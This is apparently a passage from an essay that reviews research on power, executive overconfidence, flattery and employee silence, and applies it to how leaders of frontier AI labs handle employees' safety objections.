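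In the first experiment, 57 students did the recall task and then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. An E that reads correctly from the student's own side looks backwards to anyone facing them. In the high-power group, 33 percent drew it that way, compared with 12 percent in the low-power group. The drawing shows whether people spontaneously consider how they look to others. It doesn't show whether they could do so if asked, and *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* (2013) points out that it doesn't measure how accurately they judge other people.

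Another experiment is closer to the problem of the executive and the safeguard. Forty-two students read a story in which they and a colleague had a bad meal at a restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then emailed the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcastic, but the friend had no way to know. The students rated how sincere the friend would think the message was, with higher numbers meaning more sincere. The high-power group averaged 3.74 and the low-power group 4.84, so the powerful students were more likely to assume that the friend would notice the sarcasm. A second version produced a similar result.

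In the last experiment, students judged the emotions expressed in pictures of faces. Those who had recalled having power did so less accurately than a control group. In the correlational study, people who generally felt more powerful also scored lower on a measure of perspective-taking.

The size of these effects was very uncertain. In the sarcasm experiment, the gap between the groups was 0.77 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If that were the true effect, a randomly chosen powerful student would give a more self-centred answer than a randomly chosen powerless one about 71 percent of the time. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.12 to 1.41, so the data were compatible with anything from a barely noticeable difference to a very large one.

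### Attempts to repeat them

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the sarcasm experiment in *Many Labs 3*, alongside nine other studies, using students from 20 American and Canadian institutions and an online sample. For this experiment they analysed 2,969 people, about 70 times as many as in the original. The high-power group averaged 3.75 and the low-power group 3.80. The estimated effect was 0.03, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10, which lies entirely below the original study's interval. If the true effect were 0.10, a high-power participant would give a more self-centred answer than a low-power participant about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if power had no effect.

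Local conditions don't seem to explain the difference. Only one of the 21 samples produced a statistically significant effect, and the results varied between samples no more than expected by chance. Doing this task early or late in the session made no detectable difference. More than a third of participants failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions, but those who passed showed no reliably stronger effect of power. The same participants also showed a large Stroop effect (people are slower to name the colour of a word when the word names another colour), so they were evidently paying enough attention for a robust effect to appear.

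Ebersole and colleagues caution that their result applies to the samples, materials and procedure they used. They repeated only one of the experiments, so they did not test the drawing task or the reading of faces. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, lists their project as the only attempt to repeat any part of the original paper and records it as a failed replication.

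The catalogue omits a conference poster on the drawing task, *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017). The poster reports an in-person replication and adapted online versions with American and British participants. Results were in the predicted direction only in the online American sample. The combined odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95 percent interval from 0.55 to 1.33.

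An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. In the original experiment, 33 percent of the high-power group and 12 percent of the low-power group drew a self-facing E. Those are odds of about 0.49 and 0.14, which give a ratio of about 3.6. The new interval runs from 0.55 to 1.33. If 12 percent of powerless people generally draw the letter for themselves, that interval would put the figure for powerful people between about 7 and 15 percent. It therefore rules out an effect close to the original one. This holds even if the researchers divided the odds the other way round, which their abstract does not specify, because the upper end of the inverted interval is still only 1.82.

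Power might still make people slightly more self-centred, slightly less, or leave them unchanged. The estimate is below 1, but the interval includes 1, so the result does not show that power improves perspective-taking. The combined figure also mixes a close repetition with adapted versions. If the effect appears only when people physically draw on their foreheads, the online samples could have diluted it.

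### Whether ease of recall explains the failures

Galinsky and two colleagues replied to *Many Labs 3* in a two-page commentary, *Power and Perspective-Taking* (2016). Lammers, Dubois, Galinsky and colleagues defended the recall task at greater length in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017). They argue that people draw conclusions from how hard it is to remember something. Someone who immediately remembers a time when she had power may feel powerful, while someone who struggles to think of one may conclude that she rarely has power. A replication could therefore fail because its participants found the memories hard to retrieve.

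The strongest evidence for this comes from an experiment in which 202 people had to recall either two or eight experiences of having or lacking power. Among those who recalled two, the high-power group felt more confident than the low-power group, at 5.26 against 4.09 on a seven-point scale. Among those who recalled eight, the averages were 4.76 and 4.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, 116 people did the two-experience task and only 86 did the eight-experience task. A split this uneven would arise only about 4 percent of the time if each person had an equal chance of either task. Some people may have given up on the harder task, so the two groups may not be comparable.

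Even if ease of recall affects confidence, Lammers and colleagues did not test whether it affects perspective-taking. It could explain the result of *Many Labs 3* only if so many participants struggled that they cancelled out the effect among everyone else, which seems unlikely. In the three experiments where Lammers and colleagues only measured ease, participants rated it above 5 out of 7 on average, and in two of those experiments recalling power still had no reliable overall effect. Ebersole and colleagues also found that the effect did not depend on how much participants wrote, although length is only a rough guide to how easily a memory came.

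If the argument is right, failures to find the effect in students are weaker grounds for dismissing the original findings when the question is about the head of a frontier lab. He would easily remember a time when he had power, so he would resemble the participants in whom the effect is supposed to be strongest. This is a reason to test executives, since the argument alone can't establish that the effect occurs in them.

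Lammers and colleagues also answered a warning from Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, that participants might guess what the experimenter was studying and behave accordingly. People who had to recall eight experiences had the most reason to notice that the study was about power, yet showed the weakest effect. This is a fair reply, though people annoyed by a tedious task may also be less willing to behave as the experimenter hopes.

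### Remembering power and holding it

A student who writes about the summer she supervised other lifeguards has no power over anyone in the room. Unlike her, a chief executive may spend years making dozens of decisions a day while people flatter him and keep bad news from him. This could damage his perspective-taking far more than a few minutes of writing would, or long experience of managing people could improve it. The original results and the failed replications are therefore good evidence about the effects of recalling power, but much weaker evidence about the effects of holding it.

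It is also unclear how reliably the recall task makes people feel powerful. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, used the task to test whether power improves golf putting. In their first experiment, with 73 participants, independent raters saw far more power in the high-power group's essays than in the control group's (5.43 against 1.25 on an eight-point scale). But the participants themselves reported almost equal control over the situations they had described (3.53 against 3.27 on a five-point scale). In the second experiment, the participants' own ratings differed clearly (3.94 against 3.23). A researcher who checks only the essays therefore can't tell whether the participants themselves would report a difference.

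*How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* raises the possibility that some participants dwell on the context of the event they recall, which might put them in the habit of thinking about what others had in mind. For example, someone who remembers settling a quarrel between two employees may spend several minutes practising perspective-taking just before the experimenter tests it.

### Which group changed

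The drawing and sarcasm experiments, like See's laboratory study of advice, had no neutral group, so they cannot show whether power or powerlessness changed people's behavior. If 20 percent of people in a neutral state draw the E to face themselves, both matter. If the neutral figure is 12 percent, the same as in the powerless group, only power matters. If it is 33 percent, the same as in the powerful group, power has no effect and powerlessness makes people more attentive to others. In that last case, power would not make a chief executive worse at perspective-taking, and efforts to improve his would target the wrong problem.

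This weakness is common in the field. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies and found that 257 compared high with low power without a control group. Among these studies whose discussions they could code, 52.5 percent attributed the result to high power and only 6.2 percent to low power, though the design gave no basis for either conclusion.

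In the sarcasm experiment, the high-power participants' average was nearly identical in the original and the replication (3.74 and 3.75), while the low-power average fell from 4.84 to 3.80. This suggests that the original's low-power students were unusual, and that the experiment may never have shown a deficit among the powerful. It is only a hint, because the two studies drew on different populations and the original low-power group was tiny.

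A missing control group can also hide an effect. Schaerer and colleagues argue that people at both ends of an unequal relationship may become more calculating than equals, and in their experiments high-power and low-power participants treated others as objects to the same extent. If both groups in *Many Labs 3* had become equally worse at perspective-taking, comparing them would have shown no difference. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the study could not have detected it.

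The experiment on reading faces avoids this problem because it compared powerful participants with a control group, but the large replication left that experiment out. When researchers repeat other studies with a control group, the effects of recalled power can be hard to find. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (Mayiwar and Lai, 2019), an experiment with 295 people, found that neither recalling influence over others nor recalling freedom from others' influence reliably changed stereotyping compared with the control condition. *Social and Personal Power*, the original researchers' reply, argues that an unreliable measure weakened the results on stereotyping and that the data were still compatible with medium-sized effects.

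### People with real or assigned power

Studies that assign people a role, or recruit people who already have one, avoid some of the problems with recall tasks, but their results are mixed. Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall found in *Give a person power and he or she will show interpersonal sensitivity* (2009) that high-power participants judged other people more accurately than low-power participants. This held both when they assigned roles and when they used a recall task, so the same kind of manipulation has produced opposite results in different studies. Overbeck and Park reported in *When power does not corrupt* (2001) that people in powerful roles were better at telling apart the individuals they dealt with.

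One explanation is that power makes people pursue whatever goals they already have. In a later paper, *Powerful perceivers, powerless objects* (2006), Overbeck and Park found that people with power paid more attention to individuals when their organisation's goals centred on people rather than products. Similarly, in *Social power facilitates the effect of prosocial orientation on empathic accuracy* (2011), Côté and colleagues found that among employees in powerful positions, those who cared more about others were also better at reading emotions. This link was weaker among employees with less power. If this explanation is right, promotion could make a considerate manager more perceptive and an inconsiderate one less so, and an average across both would show little effect.

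Other findings are less encouraging. In *Power can increase stereotyping* (2010), Guinote and Phillips found that managers in the hotel industry relied more on stereotypes than subordinates did. Dietze and Knowles tested 881 people across four studies, two of them preregistered replications, and found that people from higher social classes were worse at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and made more mistakes when asked to see a scene from another person's position. This evidence is stronger than most of the work on recalled power, but it concerns class rather than power. A wealthy person may have no employees, and the difference could come from upbringing, education or habits unrelated to control over others.

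Like See's survey, these comparisons between existing groups cannot separate the effects of a position from the traits that help people reach it. Companies may promote people who are good at reading others, which would hide any harm power does afterwards. Or they may promote people who don't much care what others think, which would make power look more harmful than it is. Following the same people before and after promotion would help separate these possibilities.

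The closest recent meta-analysis, *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), examines whether power makes people less helpful or generous. A model that pooled 105 results and allowed for the share of women in each sample estimated the effect of power on prosocial behavior at −0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.10. The results varied widely between studies. Power may affect people differently, but differences in method could also explain this variation. A person can understand a colleague without helping her, so the analysis cannot settle whether power reduces perspective-taking.

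### How much confidence the link deserves

The claim that power generally makes people worse at perspective-taking deserves little confidence. The largest test found an effect close to zero, the results in the poster on the drawing task rule out an effect close to the original one, and several studies that assigned roles found the reverse. A small effect remains possible, as does a larger one among people who have held real power for years, but researchers have not shown either. The idea that power amplifies a person's existing goals explains more of the findings, but it also rests on a handful of studies, none of which has been tested on the scale of *Many Labs 3*.

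The doubts about the recall task also affect the research on advice, but less severely. Confidence seems to explain part of the effect on advice, and Lammers and colleagues found that recalling power raised confidence overall in both experiments where they measured it. See and colleagues found no sign that the effect on advice depends on perspective-taking, so the prediction about lab leaders could hold even if power doesn't reduce perspective-taking. A chief executive's power alone is a poor guide to whether he understands what worries his staff, so a board member who wants to know should ask the staff.

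## Judging whether the findings extend to chief executives

The experiments on power relied mostly on students and online volunteers. Few chief executives will take part in experiments, so management researchers infer their traits from records such as the stock options they keep, the way newspapers describe them, how much more they earn than their deputies, and the size of their photographs in annual reports. These studies examine chief executives themselves, but they measure confidence and listening much less directly than experiments do.

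### Power, overconfidence, narcissism and hubris

People often use these four words interchangeably in writing about failed companies. A powerful chief executive can still judge his own abilities accurately. Overconfidence means trusting one's judgment more than its accuracy warrants. Schumacher, Keck and Tang (2020) distinguish three forms of it in *Biased interpretation of performance feedback*: being too certain that one's beliefs are right, ranking oneself too highly against other people, and overrating one's own skills. A lab leader may show only one of these. For example, he might think his rivals are as able as he is and still be far too sure that a model is safe.

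Narcissism involves a constant need for admiration and usually an inflated view of one's abilities. Hubris is closer to overconfidence, and Picone, Dagnino and Minà (2014), in *The origin of failure*, describe it as overconfidence mixed with excessive pride. Schumacher and colleagues note that some researchers trace hubris to outside praise and expect it to end in ruin. If ruin is part of the definition, the idea is hard to test, because nobody can identify hubris until the company has failed.

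These traits would probably affect how an executive responds to a safety objection in different ways. An overconfident executive may reject a warning because he trusts his own estimate, but he might still accept a test result that he can't explain away. A narcissistic executive may care more about the audience, and accept a warning in private that he would reject in front of the whole company. A powerful executive with neither trait may weigh the warning well, but nobody can overrule him if he gets it wrong.

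### Inferring confidence from company records

In an early study of this kind, published in 1997, Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick examined 106 large acquisitions and asked why some buyers paid much more than the target's market price. They used three signs of hubris: the buyer's recent performance, recent press praise for its chief executive, and the chief executive's pay relative to that of the next-highest-paid executive. *Toads and acquisitions* (2008), by a former colleague of Hayward's, recounts that they measured praise by counting favourable articles in the business press. All three signs were associated with higher premiums, and buyers whose chief executives showed more hubris lost more of their shareholders' money.

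The link between hubris and premiums was stronger when the board contained many company insiders and the chief executive also chaired it. This suggests that power can do harm without changing how anyone thinks, because a compliant board may approve an overconfident plan that an independent board would reject.

Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate judged chief executives' confidence by when they exercised their stock options. A stock option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, so once the market price is well above it, he can exercise the option and sell at a profit. His job and much of his wealth already depend on the company, so a cautious executive would usually cash in and invest elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate treated those who held on as overconfident about what the company would achieve under them. In 2005 they reported that these executives' investment spending depended more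 on how much cash their companies generated. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008) they found that the odds of making an acquisition were 65 percent higher under an overconfident chief executive. Investors also reacted worse to these deals, with the buyer's shares falling by about 0.9 percent around the announcement, compared with 0.12 percent for other chief executives.

Arijit Chatterjee and Hambrick studied narcissism among 111 chief executives in the computer industry in 2007. They measured it by signs such as how prominently the annual report displayed the chief executive's photograph, how often press releases named him, how often he said "I" in interviews, and how his pay compared with that of the second-highest-paid executive. According to strategy+business' *The Line between Confidence and Hubris*, the more narcissistic executives made more and larger acquisitions, and their companies'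 results swung between extremes. On average, though, those companies did no better or worse than others.

These three research programmes show that confident or self-important executives act more boldly. They provide little evidence about how such executives treat people who disagree with them, because an executive can listen carefully to objections and still make a bold decision.

### How well the measures work

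An executive may hold on to his options because he knows good news is coming, wants to reassure investors or would rather pay the tax later. Newspapers may call him confident because his company is doing well. If both measures captured the same trait accurately, they should usually agree. But Schumacher and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between them, so an executive's score on one is almost no help in predicting his score on the other.

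The measures also classify many people as overconfident. The option measure did so for 64 percent of the observations in Schumacher's sample. In a study of 3,300 chief executives that the University of Iowa publicised, between 36 and 51 percent counted as overconfident each year. Because the label fits so many executives, a board can't use it to judge whether its own chief executive is unusual.

Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, checked the option measure against detailed assessments of chief executives' personalities. Those who held on to their options had many of the traits associated with overconfidence, which supports the measure, but they also scored lower on general ability. Some of the poor decisions that researchers blame on overconfidence may therefore be due to lower ability.

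A more direct method is to compare executives' forecasts with what happened. Over ten years, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns for *Managerial Miscalibration*. The executives gave ranges meant to contain the actual return 80 percent of the time, but the ranges contained it only 36 percent of the time. Executives who were too certain about the market were also too certain about their own companies. The study is strong evidence that senior executives are overconfident, but it doesn't show that they are more overconfident than other people, since most people give ranges that are too narrow.

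### Whether overconfident leaders learn from their errors

Profit forecasts are a cleaner test of how leaders respond to being wrong. Many companies predict their annual profit and later publish the actual figure, so the chief executive learns how far off the forecast was. *Making the same mistake all over again* (Chen, Crossland and Luo, 2015) used these errors to study resistance to corrective feedback among more than 300 chief executives over 15 years. It measured overconfidence from press coverage, unexercised stock options and recent successes. After an error, the more overconfident executives improved their next forecasts less.

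The difference was larger for forecasts made long before the end of the financial year. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Your Firm Afford an Overconfident CEO?*, Chen suggests that this is because outside events are easier to blame when they have had more time to intervene. If he is right, AI safety is an unfavourable setting, because harm from a model may take years to appear and have several possible causes. Chen also expects companies with very overconfident leaders to react slowly to major accidents, but the study did not test this.

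Another of the study's results complicates the main one. Executives with low overconfidence were more likely to stop issuing forecasts after a large error, while overconfident ones carried on. Stopping is a different response from making better forecasts. Also, if the cautious executives who stopped were the worst forecasters, those who remained would appear to have learned more than cautious executives in general did.

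Schumacher and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 5,482 annual observations of American manufacturers. Companies that fall short of their profit targets tend to take more risk to catch up, but this reaction was weaker under overconfident chief executives. The effect was small. A one-standard-deviation change in the term combining poor results with overconfidence shifted risk-taking by 0.046 standard deviations on the option measure and 0.028 on the press measure. An effect this small can be detectable across hundreds of companies but not in any single one.

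A missed forecast is also harder to dispute than a safety objection. The executive can argue about what caused the published profit figure, but not about the figure itself. When a researcher warns about an unreleased model, the executive can dispute whether the danger exists. Someone who resists feedback from missed forecasts will probably resist safety objections at least as much, but this is an inference from the forecasting studies, not one of their findings.

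### Flattery, and what leaders do with bad news

People around a powerful leader have reasons to praise him, whatever they think. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, tested whether this praise makes chief executives overconfident and slow to abandon failing strategies. They surveyed chief executives of large American companies and included 451 in their analysis. They also asked 3,135 directors and senior managers how often they had flattered these executives.

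In the survey, the average respondent had overstated the chief executive's insight into a strategic issue 3.64 times in the previous year, and had agreed with his view on strategy 3.31 times without fully sharing it. Chief executives with higher social standing, which the researchers measured by signs such as board seats and elite degrees, received more of this insincere praise and agreement, especially from people with less standing.

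Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by comparing each chief executive's rating of his own strategic judgment and leadership with his colleagues' ratings of him. Executives who received more flattery overrated themselves more, but the correlation was only 0.24, so flattery on its own accounted for about 6 percent of the variation. When their companies performed poorly, the flattered and overconfident executives changed strategy less over the next two years. Their companies' results then tended to stay poor, and the executives were eventually more likely to lose their jobs.

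Flattered executives received as much negative information as everyone else about performance, competitors and how their strategies were working, but it had less effect on what they did. A lab's chief executive could therefore receive every safety report and still change nothing, because the people who send the reports also praise his judgment.

Overconfident people may also attract flattery, which would produce the same correlation. Park and colleagues controlled for overconfidence a year earlier among 313 of the executives, and their results held. That makes reverse causation less likely, though some other difference between executives who get a lot of praise and those who get little could still explain the correlation. Most of the flatterers worked at other companies, so the study is better evidence about praise from peers and outside directors than about praise from staff. Leaders of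 frontier labs get plenty of both, along with attention from investors, heads of government and the press.

### Whose advice executives seek

Chief executives choose their own advisers, whereas in laboratory experiments the experimenter chooses them. In *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends*, McDonald and Westphal (2003) found that chief executives choose differently when their companies perform poorly. The researchers surveyed chief executives at 600 of the largest American companies in 1999 and analysed 241 replies. On average, these executives had asked senior managers at other companies for strategic advice about nine times in the previous year. Friends gave 74 percent of this advice and people in the same industry gave 75 percent, with some advisers belonging to both groups.

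Executives whose companies were doing poorly asked for about as much advice overall as other executives, but relied more on friends and on executives in their own industry. The paper's estimates imply that when a company's stock market valuation was one standard deviation lower, its chief executive consulted friends about 11 percent more often and other people about 10 percent less often. These chief executives also consulted executives in their own industry about 31 percent more often and those in other industries about 19 percent less often. Companies whose leaders relied more on friends then changed strategy less, and they performed worse three to four years later.

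McDonald and Westphal think that poor results make chief executives unsure of their beliefs, and that friends help restore their certainty. The survey didn't record what the friends said, so they may sometimes have given good reasons for not changing strategy. Still, the result shows why the frequency with which a leader consults people is a poor measure of openness. A chief executive facing a safety objection could spend a week asking for advice but speak only to other founders who have made the same bet on AI.

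Independent boards did not prevent this. Chief executives consulted friends about 39 percent more often when someone else chaired the board, and they also relied more on friends when they had appointed fewer of their directors. A closely watched executive may want reassurance from someone who can't fire him. A later study, McDonald, Khanna and Westphal's *Getting Them To Think Outside The Circle* (2008), had more encouraging results, linking governance arrangements to advice-seeking that improves company performance. Westphal co-wrote both studies and the one on flattery, and all three depend on what executives reported about their own dealings, so they corroborate one another less than work by separate teams would.

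Something similar may happen within companies. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Confirming behaviour* (2020) describes research in which chief executives of struggling companies consulted internal advisers who were less likely to offer fresh insight. Hadlock, Huang and colleagues found in *Protecting Your Friends* that division managers with connections to the chief executive were more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Those connections protected managers who performed poorly, and connected managers showed no special ability to improve results. Over several years, such promotions could surround a leader with allies even if the leader never punishes a critic.

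### Powerful chief executives and extreme results

Most of the overconfidence studies do not measure power. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) measured it in 336 large American companies between 1992 and 1999. The paper counted a chief executive as more powerful if he had founded the company, was the only manager on its board, or held the top titles alone, for example as both chairman and president. Companies with powerful chief executives had more variable stock returns, and the evidence was clearest for founders.

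Their explanation is statistical and doesn't assume that power changes anyone's psychology. When several executives decide together, their individual errors partly cancel, as they did in the coin-jar example. If four people have equal influence and make independent errors of the same typical size, the group's typical error is half that of one person. When a chief executive decides alone, no one else's judgment offsets his, so the company gets the full effect of both his good and his bad judgments.

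The benefit shrinks when people make similar mistakes. If the errors of the same four people have a correlation of 0.5, the group's typical error is only about a fifth smaller than one person's. This matters at a lab whose senior people founded it together because they agreed about AI. The seven co-founders who share control of Anthropic's votes can check one another's personal misjudgments better than they can check beliefs that all seven hold.

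More recent work suggests that powerful executives can also be cautious. In *CEO Power and Dispersion of Acquirer Returns*, Gong, Guo and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,180 American acquisitions announced between 1996 and 2023. They measured power with an index of five signs, including whether the chief executive also chaired the board and whether few of its directors were independent. Deals made by more powerful chief executives produced fewer extreme stock market reactions. A one-standard-deviation rise in power was associated with a 5.69 percent smaller average gain when investors liked the deal and a 5.05 percent smaller average loss when they didn't.

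Gong and colleagues argue that a failed acquisition is so visible that a chief executive can lose his reputation or job over it, and that powerful executives use their freedom to avoid such deals. Both studies can be right, because one covers a company's overall returns and the other covers a single kind of visible decision. Gong and colleagues also cite reviews by Brahma and Economou (2024) and Ozgen and colleagues (2025), which emphasise how much the effects of power depend on the setting.

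For an AI lab, it then matters which failure its leader fears most. If he expects to be blamed for a harmful model, power may let him delay it despite pressure from investors. If he is more afraid of losing customers to a rival, launching on schedule will look safer. A founder who controls the votes also has less reason to fear dismissal over either mistake, which weakens the motive for caution that Gong and colleagues describe.

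Company results are in any case a noisy guide to how a leader behaves. Board Agenda's *Do we overestimate impact CEOs on company performance* (2021) reports a study by Bris and Zargari in which chief executives explained only about 2 percent of the variation in stock returns. Park and colleagues cite estimates that chief executives explain 29 to 32 percent of the variation in American companies' profitability. These figures measure different outcomes, so they aren't directly comparable, but neither justifies inferring a leader's character from the company's share price.

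### Founders and selection into leadership

Each of the five lab heads co-founded either the lab he runs or the company that owns it, so evidence on founders is especially relevant. In 2017, Lee, Hwang and Chen compared founders who still ran large American companies with professional chief executives. The founders appeared more overconfident, judging by the tone of their tweets and investor calls, their profit forecasts and their use of stock options. Schumacher and colleagues cite this work as evidence that founders' overconfidence persists long after their companies go public.

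Founders may have been overconfident before they ran a company. Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 are overconfident. If all 200 start companies but only 80 of the other 800 do, 71 percent of the 280 founders will be overconfident, even though power hasn't changed any of them. Selection can continue after that, because investors may prefer founders who sound certain, and boards may promote the managers who promise the most.

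A founder's success is also hard to interpret. The people who built frontier labs bet on an approach that many experts doubted, and they were right about a great deal. Suppose 30 percent of founders have excellent judgment and succeed half the time, while the rest succeed 20 percent of the time. Success would then raise the chance that a founder has excellent judgment from 30 percent to about 52 percent (0.15 / 0.29). That is a good reason to trust him more, but he could easily treat his record as proof. His record also concerns whether AI would become powerful and valuable, not whether a particular model is safe to release.

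Company results can also affect a chief executive's power. A chief executive whose company does well may receive more titles, more loyal directors and better press, which researchers then count as signs of power or hubris. Adams and colleagues ran further tests and concluded that their results were consistent with power causing variability in company performance. Most of the other studies can show that confident leaders behave differently, but not that their position made them confident.

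The remedy depends on whether a lab leader was already overconfident before he took power, though this may not matter to someone who has to deal with him today. If power made him overconfident, taking some of it away should make him listen better. If selection is the cause, he will remain overconfident with fewer votes, and the gain will come from other people's ability to overrule him.

### The hubris syndrome

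In *Hubris syndrome* (2009), David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who had trained in neurology, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that holding great power can itself cause a disorder in leaders. They listed 14 signs, including contempt for other people's advice. A diagnosis required at least three, including at least one of the five that belong to no recognised personality disorder. Most of the other signs overlap with narcissistic personality disorder. They expected the syndrome to appear after a leader gained power and usually to fade once the leader lost it.

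David Owen and Jonathan Davidson based their account of hubris syndrome on the lives of American presidents and British prime ministers over about a century. They did not study company executives. They judged that a few leaders had the syndrome, including Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush, but they already knew how these careers had turned out and did not use independent raters who lacked that knowledge. Psychiatry's main diagnostic manual doesn't include the syndrome. It is best treated as a hypothesis about change over time, which researchers could test by assessing leaders before, during and after their time in power, and not as a basis for diagnosing a chief executive from interviews.

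### What carries over to AI labs

No study described here traces how a chief executive's power affects his confidence and, in turn, his treatment of an employee who objects. Chen, Park and their colleagues measured confidence and how leaders responded to bad financial results, rather than to employees' objections. Adams, Gong and their colleagues measured power, but they looked at what happened to the company's shares. The research on executives therefore makes it more plausible that overconfident lab leaders discount warnings, but it adds much less support to the claim that power makes them do so.

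The usual measures of confidence also work poorly for lab leaders. A founder may keep his shares because they give him control, so holding them is weak evidence of confidence. The press would use words such as "cautious" for a leader who warns the public about AI, even if he had no doubt that his own company should build it. And the studies of flattery and advice-seeking centred on how leaders respond to poor financial results, while the leading labs have been growing quickly. A lab may have a serious safety problem while its revenue soars, and its board would then not see the poor results that normally lead boards to question strategy.

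The flattered executives in Park's study were eventually more likely to be dismissed, but bad results may not lead to the dismissal of Zuckerberg or Musk, who can replace directors who turn against them. Altman and Amodei are more vulnerable to dismissal, at least on paper.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is the most promising method to borrow from this research. Lab leaders often make dated predictions about what their models will do, when a product will be ready, or how soon a safeguard will work. A board could record each prediction and how certain the leader said he was, compare it with what happened, and check whether he adjusted his next estimates after an error. The board would need dozens of predictions to learn much, and a leader who is good at predicting progress might not be good at predicting harm. But unlike an average across other companies, the record would measure this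 leader's own judgment on questions close to the ones his staff raise.

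## Finding where an objection stops inside a company

A board can learn how its chief executive handles the information he has by comparing his forecasts with what happened, but this won't reveal warnings that never reached him. To find those, someone has to follow objections from when an employee first notices a danger.

| Step | What can stop the objection | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Nobody runs the right test, or the person who would recognise the danger has no access to the model | Test plans, staffing, access records |
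| Voiced | The employee expects speaking to be useless or costly | Anonymous surveys, exit interviews |
| Passed upward | A manager softens the objection, delays it or drops it | The original message beside the version that executives saw |
| Heard by a decision-maker | It arrives too late, or the leader talks over it | Dates of messages, minutes of meetings |
| Weighed | The leader dismisses it without examining the evidence | Extra tests, outside opinions, written reasons |
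| Answered | The objector gets no reasons, or gets punished | The reply, and her later pay and duties |

Suppose a lab's employees notice 100 serious problems in a year. They raise 50, and their managers pass 20 of those on to the chief executive, who acts on 15. He can truthfully tell his board that he acts on three-quarters of the objections he receives. Yet 85 of the 100 problems got no action from him, and 80 of those never reached him.

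Power can stop an objection early or late in this path. Early on, it mainly affects the employee, who has to decide whether to challenge someone who controls her pay and her next project. If the objection reaches the leader, he or she can reject it and keep that decision from being reversed. The experiments on advice cover only this later stage.

### Why employees stay silent

Employee silence means that staff withhold a concern because they expect that raising it would be useless or would hurt them. It doesn't include employees who have no concern to raise. Silence is hard to measure because, from outside, a team with no concerns looks the same as a team that has given up on raising them.

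Interviews give a rough idea of how many employees keep concerns to themselves. Psych Safety's *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* summarises a 2003 study in which Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also taking MBA classes. Thirty-four could recall at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise, and only about half usually felt comfortable voicing concerns. The interviews don't show how often people stayed silent, because someone who did so once in ten years would count among the 34.

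They most often withheld concerns about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor. Safety objections often imply such criticism. A researcher who tells an executive that a model needs another month of testing also implies that somebody, possibly someone in the room, planned the testing badly.

Morrison later studied how power affects silence with Kelly See, who also led the research on power and advice, and Caitlin Pan. They ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports that people who felt they had little power relative to others at work were more likely to keep concerns to themselves. The effect was significantly weaker among those who saw their supervisor as open to input. Morrison's explanation, in Fox Business' *Why Employees Won't Tell You What They Really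 Think*, is that people who feel they have little power are less confident and optimistic, and so less likely to believe that speaking up will make a difference.

If both lines of research are right, the same inequality makes the leader surer of his own judgment and the employee less sure that hers is worth voicing. But these studies found that openness helped when it came from the immediate supervisor. A junior researcher at a founder-controlled lab may talk freely to an approachable team leader, but her objection then depends on the team leader's willingness to repeat it to someone more intimidating.

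Feeling resigned may keep employees quiet more than fear does. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, a summary of Morrison's 2023 review of the field, describes a 33-country study of power distance, or how readily people in a culture accept unequal power. Where power distance was higher, employees more often kept quiet because they were resigned or wanted to protect others, but not because they were afraid. Differences between countries may not carry over to differences between companies, but the result suggests that a promise not to retaliate could leave many employees as quiet as before, because they had expected to be ignored rather than punished.

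The same review describes research on employees who had more access to formal channels such as suggestion boxes. They used the channels to share helpful ideas, but selectively withheld more of what might upset the group. A lab that opens a new reporting channel could therefore receive many suggestions and still miss the objections it most needs.

Commitment to the work doesn't guarantee that people will speak either. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2008) describes a study of nurses, many of whom were proud of their profession and attached to their hospitals. These feelings did not reduce silence unless the workgroup as a whole saw its environment as fair. Nurses who were afraid to confront a problem tried to tackle it in small ways instead. Frontier labs employ many people who joined because they care about safety, and they could do something similar, such as adding a filter to a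 model without telling anyone that they think the launch is a mistake. The filter may help, but the executives who approve the launch won't know about the concern behind it.

Punishing one objector may also be enough to discourage the rest, because employees who see or hear of the penalty hold back. This is called a chilling effect. The threat of a penalty can even extend to people who have left the company, as it did with OpenAI's exit agreements. A chilling effect leaves little evidence, because employees who stay silent give the company no reason to punish them.

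### How a leader's sense of power quiets a team

An employee who is willing to speak still needs a chance to do so. In three experiments, Tost and colleagues tested whether leaders who feel powerful take that chance away. In the first, 20 teams of students simulated a Mount Everest expedition. Each member had different information, such as details about the weather, supplies or the climbers' health, so a team did well only if its members shared what they knew. The day before, half the leaders had written four or five sentences about a time when they had power over someone. The other leaders had no writing task.

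Teammates estimated that the leaders who had written about power did 33 percent of the talking, compared with 19 percent for the other leaders. They also rated these leaders as less open to suggestions, giving them 4.84 on a seven-point scale and the other leaders 5.37. These leaders' teams achieved 59 percent of their goals, and the other teams achieved 76 percent.

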